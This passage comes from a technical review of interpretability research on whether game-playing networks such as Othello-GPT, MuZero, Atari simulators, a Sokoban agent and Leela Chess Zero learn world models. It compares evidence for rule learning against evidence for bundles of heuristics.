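Editing the fifth layer now had essentially no effect, but editing the second or third layer moved the predictions strongly towards DelFlank. Editing the second layer also raised the accuracy of the fifth-layer DelFlank probe from 67.1% to 77.4%, so it partly restored the board information that the network had dropped.

Researchers can edit both networks to change which rules apply, but the edits don't show how the networks carry out either set of rules. The circuit in the first network helps choose between flipping two discs and flipping three, but the flipping happens elsewhere. Chawla and colleagues trained each network only once, so nobody knows whether another training run would put the choice between ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip in the same layers.

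## Has the network learned the rules or a collection of shortcuts?

Researchers can read the board from Othello-GPT's activations, and editing the network's representation of the board changes the moves it predicts. Some conclude that the network has a model of the game. Freeborn, for example, says it learned a hidden model of both the board and the rules. Yuan and Søgaard conclude something similar from the agreement between language models trained on Othello.

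Others think that nearly perfect play can come from many local regularities that hold in the training games but fail elsewhere. Jennifer Lin and colleagues, who traced the network's local-rule neurons, titled their 2024 report "OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics". Quanta Magazine applies the phrase "bag of heuristics" to today's generative AI in general, meaning rules of thumb that don't form a consistent whole and may contradict one another. The two accounts predict the same behaviour on ordinary games, so researchers have looked for tests where the predictions differ.

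### Why legal moves are weak evidence

A model can score almost perfectly on legal moves without keeping track of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a simplified Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a column is a legal move as long as it has space. Suppose each column has room for 1,000 discs and a model always gives every column a probability of one in seven. The model can only be wrong when some column is full. Each column can contain anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, so no column is full in (1000/1001)⁷, or 99.3%, of all positions.

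Othello has a milder version of this problem. White can reply with C3, C5 or E3 whether Black opens with C4 or D3, although the two openings produce different boards. Checking a network's next move therefore can't show whether it distinguishes these boards. The legal moves can differ one move later. If White replies with C3, Black can play D3 after the C4 opening, but not after the D3 opening, because that square is already occupied.

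Vafa and colleagues therefore compare whole continuations, using the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages. It implies that two move lists lead to the same state if and only if exactly the same continuations are legal after both.

### Comparing continuations

The first measure, compression, uses different move lists that reach the same position. For example, "C4, C3, D3" and "D3, C3, C4" both end with white discs on C3 and E5 and black discs on C4, D3, D4, D5 and E4. White moves next, and the only legal moves are C5 and E3.

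The researchers sample 30 continuations from the network after the first list, using only moves it gives a probability above 1%. They then check whether each of those moves also gets more than 1% after the second list. If any move doesn't, the pair fails. For example, if the network gave E3 a probability of 50% after the first list and 0.5% after the second, the pair would fail as soon as a sample included E3. The compression score is the share of positions that pass.

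The second measure, distinction, uses move lists that reach different positions. Only two continuations of two moves are legal after C4 but not after D3: "C3, C2" and "C3, D3". Suppose a network accepts "C3, D3" after C4 and rejects it after D3, as it should, but accepts "C3, C2" after both. It has found one of the two real differences, so its recall is 50%. If it also wrongly rejects "C5, C6" after D3, half of the differences it draws are real, so its precision is 50%. (The actual test also uses longer continuations.)

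Vafa and colleagues applied both measures to the networks from the original Othello-GPT study.

| Network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

In a further test, the researchers replaced some of each network's moves with other legal moves while it generated games. Each replacement was either chosen at random or was the legal move to which the network assigned the lowest probability. The table shows the share of games that stayed legal.

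| Chance of replacing a move | Championship, random replacement | Championship, least likely | Random games, random replacement | Random games, least likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 66% | 70% | 99% | 98% |
| 10% | 5% | 1% | 97% | 99% |
| 25% | 1% | 1% | 97% | 96% |
| 50% | 1% | 0% | 99% | 97% |

If each move has a 1% chance of being replaced, about 55% of 60-move games contain no replacement. So among the games with at least one replacement, the championship network kept only about a quarter to a third legal.

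Cao and colleagues take these results to mean that a network can predict legal moves and have a readable board while probably memorising statistics of its training games. This is a reasonable interpretation of the championship network, but that network learned from about 140,000 games and the other from 20 million, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the kind of games and how much from their number.

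The compression score of zero may also understate what the network learned. A network trained on championship games learns to predict what experts play, and experts who prefer one order of moves may continue differently from those who prefer another. The network could therefore predict different moves after two move lists that lead to the same board, even if it represents that board the same way both times. Expert preferences don't explain the replacement test, where the network made moves that no expert could have played.

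Quanta Magazine's main example comes from another part of the same study, in which transformers learned to give directions from taxi routes in Manhattan. Quanta reports that performance "cratered" when the researchers blocked 1% of the streets. For a network trained on shortest routes, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69% when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns at random. For a network trained on random routes, the share stayed at 99%, although that network passed the compression test for only half the states. The study therefore gives good evidence that the networks' street maps were incoherent. It doesn't support the same conclusion about the Othello network trained on random games, which passed nearly every test.

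### How a network learns a new task

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test a network by training it on a new task. A few examples don't determine the answer for every other case, so any learner must extrapolate. Its tendency to do so in a particular way is its inductive bias. If a network organises Othello by board position, then after a little training on a new task about positions, it should give the same answer whenever two move lists reach the same board.

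The researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a copy of the network on 100 labelled move lists. They repeated this with 100 different sets of labels, then compared the copies' answers on other move lists. "C4, C3, D3" and "D3, C3, C4" reach the same board, so every copy should give them matching labels. "C4" and "D3" reach different boards with independent labels, so their labels should match in only about half the copies.

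Vafa and colleagues tested five types of network on Othello, including a 12-layer transformer whose top move was legal 99.9% of the time. This transformer scored 0.703 for giving the same board the same label and 0.624 for keeping different boards apart, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. If the scale is linear, pairs with the same board got the same label about 85% of the time, and pairs with different boards about 69%. They conclude that the networks play legally but don't use the board as a basis for learning new tasks.

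They suspected that the networks instead group boards by their legal next moves. To check this, they compared pairs of different boards that have the same legal moves with pairs that don't. The transformer scored 0.625 for pairs with different legal moves but only 0.458 for pairs with the same legal moves, such as the boards after C4 and D3. All five types of network showed this gap. When the researchers trained a network to output the board, it often produced a wrong board with the right legal moves.

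That is understandable, since training rewards a network only for predicting the next move. But a network that kept only the current legal moves would soon fail, because predicting later moves requires the rest of the board. Othello-GPT's high distinction scores show that its predictions depend on this other information. The information may be present but less prominent than the legal moves, so a short period of new training mostly picks up the legal moves.

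The main scores are hard to interpret because, in the same test, a transformer with random starting weights matched the trained one on the first measure (0.708) and scored higher on the second (0.843). It can't have learned anything about Othello, so high scores evidently don't require a model of the game.

The choice of test games may explain this. The researchers used 210 ten-move openings that contain the same moves in different orders, so that a network couldn't identify the board just from which squares players had used. This works for the complete openings, but they also tested the shorter move lists within them, and two shorter lists that use different squares always reach different boards. A network could therefore tell many of the boards apart without tracking flips.

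Other results from the same study favour a board model. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to judge whether Black or White had more discs, which depends on every flip so far. A transformer first trained to predict Othello moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights, so something it had learned about the board clearly helped. They also report that networks with better inductive bias scores tended to do better on three tasks of this kind, though the correlation ranged from about 0.46 to 0.97.

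It is also uncertain how far such tests reveal a general limit of prediction. The study's main example is a transformer that predicted planets' orbits extremely well. When the researchers retrained it to predict forces, its answers implied a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) attributes the failure to missing assumptions, including that nearby points in space should have similar representations. A transformer given such assumptions and a short input history did learn a Newtonian model, so a network's failure can depend on how researchers set up the training.

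### What counts as a world model

Under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, Othello-GPT contains a world model of the board if a simple function can read the position from its activations. The definition also includes conditions that rule out cases where finding the position would be trivial or irrelevant.

| Condition | Requirement | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | No equally simple function gives M from the input | Met for who owns each disc, but not for which squares are occupied |
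| Emergent | No equally simple function gives M from the output | Met |
| Causal | M determines at least some aspect of the output | Supported by edits to the board |
| Causally complete | M determines the whole output | Nearly met for random games |

The boards after C4 and D3 show why the second condition holds. Both have the same legal moves, so a perfect network would give the same output for both, and no function could recover the board from the output alone.

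For the causal condition, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg recommend testing activations that normal inputs don't produce. The successful edits to unreachable boards are tests of this kind.

They think causal completeness is too much to expect of a system like ChatGPT but possible for a small synthetic task. The compression test is directly relevant, because if the position determines the output, two move lists that reach the same position must produce the same predictions. The network trained on random games passed for 98% of positions. But the test checks only whether moves stay above a probability of 1%, so it would miss smaller effects of the move order.

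A world model can also be local, meaning that it explains the network's behaviour only for some inputs. This may best describe the championship network. Probes could recover much of the board from it in ordinary games, but nobody has shown that its representation of the board remains accurate after the replaced moves.

Since the definition doesn't require the ability to simulate moves, Othello-GPT could meet every condition without containing anything like a general rule for flipping discs. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also write that Othello-GPT both has an internal world model and uses "a variety of brittle heuristics" in its predictions.

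### When a list of shortcuts equals the rule

A programmer would write the legality rule as a short routine. It would start at an empty square, step in one direction over the opponent's discs, and check whether the line ends at one of the player's own. It would repeat this for all eight directions. A network could instead have a separate detector for each of the 960 patterns that make a move legal for one player. The detectors would give the same answers as the routine on every 8 × 8 board, including boards that no game can reach.

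The list is much longer, though, and it wouldn't work on a larger board, whereas the routine would need only the new board size. A mistake in how the routine handles diagonals would affect diagonal moves all over the board. A missing detector would affect only one move in one kind of position, so it could go unnoticed for millions of games.

For example, 36 of the 960 patterns trap six discs in a line that runs from one edge of the board to the other. Such lines are probably rare in random games. If a network lacked a detector for one of these patterns, it would give too little probability to a legal move, but its top prediction would usually still be another legal move. The usual test checks only the top prediction, so it would count that as correct.

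The detectors in this list are exact, since each pattern makes the move legal. Neuron 421 is a shortcut in a stronger sense, because it marks discs as "yours" regardless of who owned them, and later layers correct its mistakes. Rules like this depend on what tends to happen in the training games, so unusual positions could produce more errors than the later layers can correct. Othello-GPT may well combine exact detectors for legal moves with rough rules for updating the board.

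In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe a similar mixture in language models. They distinguish tracking the state of the world from having a compact circuit that connects many facts under one principle, and argue that both can exist alongside simple heuristics. Their example of a shift towards principles is grokking, in which a network seems only to memorise its training data for a long time, then suddenly starts to generalise, usually becoming simpler as it does. In their terms, Othello-GPT clearly tracks the state of its world, but the evidence that it has one compact rule is much weaker.

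### The best case for each side

Supporters of the world-model account can point out that the network trained on random games copes well with unfamiliar play, keeping almost every game legal even when the researchers replaced half its moves with the ones it rated least likely. They can also answer the objection about local rules. A transformer with eight layers can't step through a game move by move, so many small detectors working in parallel are a sensible way for it to apply the rules. On this view, the championship network shows only that 140,000 expert games were poor material for learning the rules.

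Those who think the network learned shortcuts can reply that none of this evidence distinguishes a general rule from a long list of shortcuts. If researchers edit one disc, local detectors will respond to the new board and raise the scores of the newly legal moves, just as a general routine would. The network probably also saw most patterns many times in its 20 million random training games, so its success on new games doesn't show that it could handle a pattern it had never seen.

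The tests may also have been too easy. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess networks and had an adversary play White against them, using only legal moves and trying to force an illegal reply. No network was sound, which would require its top move to be legal after every legal sequence.

One network was trained on 10 million random games to predict the next part of a move, and its results depended heavily on the test used.

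| How White chose its legal moves | Games in which the network made an illegal move |
|---|---|
| The network's own favourite | 17.2% |
| The network's least likely move | 51.6% |
| At random | 67.3% |
| To maximise the probability of an illegal reply | 97.2% |

Othello-GPT still did well when its moves were replaced with the ones it rated least likely, but in chess that was far from the strongest attack. The last method could be applied to Othello almost unchanged. Chess has more complicated rules, so we can't infer from the chess result how Othello-GPT would do.

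Balogh and Jelasity also conclude that in most of their networks the board a probe reads has no causal role in the predictions. In one of their attacks, White chose moves that made the probe's board as wrong as possible. Against the network in the table, this forced an illegal move in 54.1% of games, a lower rate than with random moves. But their probes read the last layer, where edits to Hazineh and colleagues' Othello network had no effect either. Like that network, the chess networks might use a board in earlier layers.

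Their results also suggest that training on random games isn't always better for learning the rules. Against an opponent making random moves, a network trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move in 10.7% of games, compared with 67.3% for the one trained on random games. This may be partly because a network trained on human games can checkmate a random opponent quickly, which leaves fewer moves in which to make a mistake.

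### A test that would separate them

Researchers could withhold one pattern from training, such as the one in which a disc on A4 would trap B4, C4 and D4 against a disc on E4. They would generate random games as before but discard every game in which this pattern occurs, even if the player doesn't choose A4. If they discarded only the games where the player chose it, the network would learn that A4 is illegal in those positions. The network would still see moves on A4 that are legal for other reasons, and lines of three trapped discs elsewhere on the board.

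After training, researchers would test the network on positions where the withheld pattern is the only thing that makes A4 legal. If the network uses one mechanism for many squares and directions, it should give A4 about the same probability as the other legal moves. If it relies on a separate detector for each pattern, it should give A4 almost no probability and still predict the other moves correctly. A second network, trained on the same number of games with the pattern left in, would show whether these positions are difficult even for a network that has seen the pattern.

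The test in which Li, Hopkins and colleagues withheld an opening can't settle this question, because nearly all the local patterns could still occur in games that began differently. The new test could also give a mixed result. The network might recognise a withheld pattern with one trapped disc but miss one with five, which would suggest that it shares part of the rule between squares and learns the longer lines separately.

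## Do the methods work on networks that simulate or play games from experience?

Othello-GPT learned from finished lists of moves. Many other networks learn from experience, where an agent acts in a game, observes what happens and receives rewards. Some of these networks learn to simulate the game, while others only learn to play it. Playing well requires knowing which moves are good as well as knowing the rules. Training for reward mixes this strategy with the rules, so a readable part of the network may represent either one. Games also differ in the kinds of rules they have. In a video game like Breakout, every button is always allowed, so nearly all the rules are update rules.

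### How a learned simulator works

A learned simulator of the type that Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls a latent-space world model has two main parts:

z(t) = h(o(1), …, o(t))

z(t+1) = f(z(t), a(t))

The encoder h turns the observations so far, such as screen images, into a latent state z. The dynamics step f computes the next latent state from the current one and an action a. The network can simulate several moves without new observations by applying f repeatedly. Researchers call this a rollout. f is a learned counterpart of the update rule U, but it works on latent states instead of positions.

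These equations don't require z to be a copy of the true state. Suppose a player can step or wait on each turn, and earns a point whenever the total number of steps reaches a multiple of three. The true state is the total, say 47. A network could store only the remainder after dividing by three, which is 2. One more step makes the remainder 0, so the network predicts a point. It would predict every reward correctly, but nobody could recover 47 from its latent state.

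A network trained to predict the next image keeps more information, since it has to draw the whole screen. But small objects contribute little to the error. A ball that covers one pixel of a 64 × 64 image makes up 1/4,096 of the picture, so a network can leave it out and still have a low error. A single image also doesn't show which way the ball is moving.

*Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) distinguishes a state sufficient for prediction from one sufficient for control. A network can predict well from a state that lacks distinctions needed for choosing actions, or choose actions well from a state that omits details needed for an accurate picture. A probe for the full position may therefore fail on some networks that play or simulate well.

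### MuZero's invented rules

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, plays Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. It plans by tree search, trying out sequences of moves and using a network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning. It doesn't have to learn the rules because a game engine computes each new position exactly (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Its successor MuZero searches the same way but replaces the engine with a learned model.

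Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built this model from an encoder, a dynamics step that also predicts the reward, and a third function that turns a latent state into a policy and a value. The policy gives each move a probability, and the value estimates how the game will end. During training, the model starts from a real position and takes five dynamics steps, using the moves that were actually played. The loss is

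loss = Σₖ (reward error + value error + policy error) + a small penalty on large weights

where k counts the steps. In board games, the target for the value is the final result, and the target for the policy is how often the search tried each move. No term compares the latent state with the board. The researchers write that the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics" that make its planning most accurate. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, and slightly exceeded it in Go.

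The theory behind this is value equivalence, the idea that a model can work without representing the true states, as long as it gives the right value for every way of playing that the planner might consider. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) uses MuZero as an extended example.

In *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021), de Vries and colleagues compared two ways to compute the latent state after several moves. The first encodes the real observation at that point, and the second encodes an earlier observation and applies the dynamics step for each move. In their trained networks, the two methods usually produced different latent states. The predictions may still be correct, since two different vectors can give the same policy and value. But a probe fitted to encoded positions may fail on simulated ones.

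Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) examined MuZero's latent states in *Demystifying MuZero Planning* by training it with a decoder, an extra network that turns a latent state back into a picture of the game. They did this for 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong. In the two board games, the decoded boards stayed accurate for a few simulated moves and became blurry by the twentieth. Moving objects in the Atari games blurred sooner. In Breakout, the decoder often couldn't show the ball even when the latent state came straight from a real image.

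The researchers conclude that the dynamics step effectively learned the rules of the board games. But unlike ordinary MuZero training, their training loss included the decoder's error, which put pressure on the latent states to preserve the board. In Go, a tenth of this pressure still produced clear boards, apart from a few misplaced stones around a ko, where the rules forbid an immediate recapture. The board may therefore be nearly present in ordinary MuZero too, but confirming that would require probing a network trained without the decoder.

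### Moves that should not exist

In Gomoku, two players take turns placing stones on empty points, and five in a row wins. When Guei and colleagues decoded the states in one of MuZero's search trees, they found simulated moves onto occupied points and moves made after the game had ended. The decoded boards for these moves were blurry. In one branch, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, but the predicted value still favoured Black. On average, the values stayed accurate for about ten simulated moves past the end of a game.

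Real games never contain illegal moves, so training gives the model no examples of them. MuZero can work without a clear legality rule because the policy steers the search away from moves that never occur in play. But the policy also gives bad legal moves a low probability, so we can't tell from a very low probability whether the model treats a move as illegal or just bad. Othello-GPT doesn't have this problem when it learns from random games, because every legal move is then equally likely.

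The update rule that MuZero learns also depends on its strategy. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) trained 80 agents on three tasks: Breakout, Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart). For every possible short sequence of actions, it compared the rewards the model predicted with those the real game would give. The errors were larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. They also grew with the length of the simulation, even when it followed the agent's own strategy.

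He and colleagues then replaced the policy's suggestions with equal weights for all actions, so the search could explore freely. They also removed the value network's estimates, which could have hidden faults in the model. This search worked with the true simulator, but with MuZero's learned model it did much worse in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The researchers suggest that the policy normally limits the search to actions for which the model is accurate. A learned simulator can therefore be adequate for the agent that trained it and still mispredict the results of actions that the agent never takes.

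The results for board games are better. Schrittwieser and colleagues let MuZero search for up to 10 seconds per move in Go, about a hundred times longer than in training, and it played as well as a search that used the true rules. Guei and colleagues also found that longer searches improved play in Go and Gomoku. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations.

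MuZero can tolerate errors partly because its search averages the values of many simulated positions. If the true value is 0.5 and the model predicts 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 for three positions, each prediction is wrong but their average is right. In Go, Guei and colleagues found that averages over many steps were much more accurate than single predictions, probably because some were too high and others too low. Good play is therefore weak evidence that every simulated move follows the rules.

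### Probing simulators of Breakout and Pong

IRIS and DIAMOND are simulators that predict images. IRIS compresses each 64 × 64 image into a 4 × 4 grid of tokens, each chosen from 512 possible codes, and a ten-layer transformer predicts the next tokens. DIAMOND is a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Xinyu Zhang (2026) trained probes on both, with labels from annotated Atari memory.

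In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The probes predicted numbers, such as the ball's horizontal position, so Zhang scored them by R², which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that always guesses the average. The table gives scores for linear probes on each network's best layer and for probes on the image itself.

| Property | IRIS | DIAMOND | Raw pixels |
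|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal | 0.85 | 0.81 | −1.31 |
| Ball, vertical | 0.58 | 0.57 | −0.48 |
| Paddle | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The near-perfect results for the paddle and score mean little, because a probe could read both just as well from the raw pixels. The ball is the better test, and a probe does read it more accurately from the networks than from the pixels. But an R² of 0.58 leaves 42% of the variance unexplained, so the typical error in the ball's height is about 65% (the square root of 0.42) of what it would be if the probe always guessed the average height. A nonlinear probe hardly helped, scoring 0.59 on IRIS and 0.63 on DIAMOND.

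Both networks did better in Pong, where two paddles hit a ball back and forth. Linear probes for the ball reached 0.97 in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND. Zhang suggests that Pong is easier because it has fewer objects and no bricks.

A probe that always guesses the average scores about 0, so baseline scores like −1.31 suggest that some of the pixel probes overfitted their training frames. Better-fitted probes might have recovered more information from the pixels, which would narrow the gap between the network scores and the pixel baselines.

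In IRIS, probes on the part that compresses the image already gave an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer raised this by only 0.02. The transformer predicts what happens next, so any rules should be there. Zhang thinks it may handle movement over time, which a probe on single frames could miss. Predicting a bounce, for example, requires the ball's direction and speed, and these probes didn't test for either. The results therefore show that the networks represent where some objects are, but not whether they represent how the objects move or what happens when the ball hits a brick.

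### How much a push can prove

Zhang also tested whether IRIS uses the probe directions, by pushing the activations in the middle of the transformer different distances along each one, much as in the Othello edits. Zhang measured the change in the predicted probabilities for the next tokens with KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are the same. Larger pushes changed the probabilities more, with correlations of about 0.97 for both coordinates of the ball and for the paddle. Zhang concludes from this that the network uses these representations.

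This is weak evidence, because larger pushes in almost any direction should change the output more. KL divergence is 0 when there is no push and can't be negative. For small pushes, it usually grows with the square of the push's size. For pushes of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, the correlation between their sizes and the squares of those sizes is already 0.96. A direction with no connection to the ball could therefore give nearly the same result, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions.

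The changes were also small for the ball. At a push of 40, the KL divergence was about 0.002 for the ball and 0.033 for the paddle. Zhang suggests that the model relies more on the paddle, but the same push may be large relative to the normal variation along one direction and small relative to that along another.

The Othello edits were more convincing because researchers predicted which moves would become legal and then checked their predictions. In a similar test of IRIS, researchers would push the activations along the direction for the ball's horizontal position and look at the generated image. The ball should move by the expected amount while the paddle and score stay the same. If the simulation then continues, the ball should bounce off whatever it reaches from its new position. Random pushes of the same size shouldn't have these effects.

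Zhang's other experiment replaced one image token at a time. The token for the top left region, which covers the score and some bricks, mattered most, whether the replacement was zeros, an average or a random token. This shows that the network depends on that region, but it doesn't show what the network computes from it.

### Checking the dynamics as well as the state

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, propose a stricter standard. Let s be the true state, F the true update rule, and r(s) the latent state that the encoder produces for s. They call a latent world model faithful if it meets two conditions:

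f(r(s), a) = r(F(s, a)) for every state s and action a

r(s₁) ≠ r(s₂) whenever s₁ ≠ s₂

Under the first condition, the latent state after a simulated move should match the one produced by making the real move and encoding what follows. Under the second, different states must have different latent states.

The step-counting game shows why both conditions matter. A network that stores only the remainder satisfies the first condition, because adding a step to the total has the same effect as adding a step to the remainder. It fails the second because totals of 2 and 47 have the same latent state. A network that stores the exact total but adds two for every step satisfies the second condition but fails the first. A probe would read the current total from it perfectly, even though its update rule is wrong.

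To measure the first condition, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider start a rollout at the beginning of an episode and apply the recorded actions without giving the model any new observations. After H steps, they compare the predicted latent state ẑ with the state z that the encoder produces from the observations:

LRC(H) = R²(z, ẑ)

They call this latent rollout consistency. A score of 100% means the prediction is exact, and 0% means it is no better than always predicting the average. A high score isn't enough by itself, because if a network turned every observation into nearly the same vector, its vectors would be easy to predict. So they also use probes to measure how much of the true state the latent vectors contain.

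The experiments covered three models: DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, which use rewards in training, and LeWM, which learns to predict latent states without them. The tasks were control problems, not games: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole by moving a cart, and bringing the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target. Their only rules are the laws of motion, and they have no illegal moves or opponents. But as with Othello, an exact simulator supplies the true answer.

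The table gives some results for the cart and pole. The models received either the true state or a single image plus the true velocities of the cart and pole.

| Model and input | Consistency, 10 steps | Consistency, 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, true state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2, true state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, image and velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
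| LeWM, true state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWM, image and velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

TD-MPC2 earned almost the same reward with a consistency of 5.0% as with 83.4%. DreamerV3 could also solve tasks from images despite poor rollouts. LeWM's short rollouts from images were good, but its reward was low. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider explain that DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learn a controller along with the model, so the controller can compensate for errors. LeWM has no such controller and depends on planning with its model. Thirty steps cover only 0.6 seconds, too short to plan the whole swing.

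The researchers conclude that none of these models solves its task by modelling the dynamics faithfully. The evidence supports this well for models that receive images, but LeWM is nearly an exception when it receives the true state, because its rollouts are then almost perfect and it earns a reward of 757.

The choice of test data may also make DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 look worse. The researchers measured consistency on episodes with random actions. These two models learned from their own increasingly skilled behaviour, while half of LeWM's training episodes used the same kind of random actions as the test. A model could be accurate in the states its controller normally reaches and inaccurate elsewhere, as He and colleagues found with MuZero. The test data can't be the whole explanation, because TD-MPC2 did well on the same test when it received the true state.

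Missing velocities explain part of the difference between images and true states. Across the three tasks, the probes' errors for positions were usually 0% to 7% of those of a control trained on shuffled labels, while their errors for velocities were 3% to 22%. When TD-MPC2 received three images, its consistency after 10 steps was 29.6%. Adding the true velocities raised this to 80.8% but changed the reward little. Probing only positions would have missed much of the problem.

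### Perfect probes, wrong rules

To show that probes can't detect every failure, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also constructed a case without a learned model. They planned with the true simulator of the cart and pole, but added random errors to its update rule. The encoder passed on the true state, so a probe could read it perfectly at every noise level. But as the noise increased, rollouts became less accurate and the reward fell.

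The equivalent in Othello would be a program that stores the board correctly but sometimes flips the wrong discs when it plans ahead. If the program receives the real board after every move, a probe on its current position would never find a mistake.

The example proves the failure is possible, but it doesn't show how often training produces it. A learned encoder and dynamics step may also share errors, whereas the researchers changed only one of them.

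They also tried the reverse, leaving the simulator exact and adding noise to the encoder. The probes still read the state well, and the reward could stay high, but rollout consistency collapsed because small errors at the start grew during the simulation. We therefore can't tell from low consistency alone whether the model learned the wrong rules or started from slightly wrong states. Researchers could separate the two by starting the learned dynamics from the latent states of many known positions and checking single steps, including ones the agent would rarely choose.

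### A transition rule in a Sokoban network

The networks discussed so far contain a part built to simulate the game. A network trained only to play has no such part, but it may still learn some of the rules because planning requires them. The clearest example comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a maze onto goal squares. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable.

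In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a recurrent network, which carries its activations from one step to the next. It learned by model-free reinforcement learning, which rewards good play but does not train the network to predict the next position. From the network's activations, the researchers could read a plan that predicted the agent's actions about 50 steps in advance, and they report that this plan has a causal effect on what the agent does. The plan became longer and better over the first few steps of a puzzle. At the start of some levels, the agent walked in circles, which gave the network extra time to compute.

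The later paper *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of how the network builds these plans. The network is convolutional, so its activations form grids that match the layout of the puzzle. Each grid, called a channel, has one number per square. Some channels stand for a direction. A high number on a square in the "right" channel means that if a box is on that square, the agent will push it right.

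The network updates these grids with kernels, small tables of weights that compute each square's new number from the numbers around it. Consider a row of five squares with a box on the second and a goal on the fifth. The "right" channel might start as (0, 1, 0, 0, 0). A kernel that copies each number one square to the right, while keeping the old ones, would turn this into (0, 1, 1, 0, 0) and then (0, 1, 1, 1, 0). The channel now holds a plan to push the box right from the second, third and fourth squares, which brings it to the goal. (The real numbers are less tidy.)

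The shift by one square is part of Sokoban's update rule, because pushing a box right moves it one square to the right. The weights encode this shift, so it applies in every puzzle. The path is strategy that the network stores in its activations, which change from puzzle to puzzle. The network also extends paths backwards from the goals. If a path has to be abandoned, kernels carry negative numbers back along it, erasing its last few steps so that an alternative can form. The numbers therefore also indicate how promising a path is, much like the value estimates in an ordinary search program.

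This is closer to reading a rule from the weights than anything researchers have found for flipping in Othello-GPT. One reason may be that a convolutional network, unlike Othello-GPT, has grids that match the board and applies the same kernel at every square, so it needs to learn the effect of a push only once for each direction. The earlier Sokoban study also extended the trained network to much larger puzzles, as we would expect from a rule that doesn't depend on board size.

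Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call their reverse-engineering partial and say that the kernels encode part of a transition model. A full set of rules would also have to cover walls, other boxes and where the player must stand to push.

### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program based on AlphaZero. Both combine a neural network with a tree search and get the rules from ordinary code. The network can choose a move in a single pass without the search, which raises the question of whether its internal computation includes later moves.

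In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues studied whether a chess network considers future moves. They chose difficult tactical puzzles that the network solved and that had one clearly best line of play. They then replaced the activations for single squares and measured how the probability of the correct move changed. Replacing activations for squares where pieces would land later in the line had unusually large effects. Setting a single attention link between relevant squares to zero also had a large effect.

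The researchers conclude that look-ahead is important in many tactical positions, but they don't have a precise account of how it works. They also followed only one line of play, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. Cruz also reports evidence that the network considers several lines. Both effects depended strongly on the position.

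Look-ahead can exist without determining the network's move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests on "forgotten puzzles", where the correct move ends up with only residual probability, to find out whether look-ahead fails in these puzzles or something else overrides it.

The tests measure changes in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. A fall from 80% to 50% lowers the log-odds by 1.39, and so does a fall from 10% to 2.7%. This lets researchers detect the effect of look-ahead even when the network gives another move a higher probability. The study concludes that learned priors, or general preferences about which moves tend to be good, override the look-ahead. A bad move therefore doesn't prove that the network's look-ahead missed the good one.

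This is mainly a finding about strategy. To look ahead, the network must represent some of the consequences of a move, such as which squares a knight attacks from its new position. But identifying an important square several moves ahead shows where the network's plan leads, not how the network applies the rules for knights. To study how it applies rules, researchers could change whether a later move is legal, for example by adding a piece that blocks a rook, and trace how the network represents the change.

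### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The AlphaZero studies are even more clearly about strategy. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues developed a method for extracting from AlphaZero chess concepts that people might not already have. They tested whether four top grandmasters could learn the concepts from example positions, and all four got better at solving such positions.

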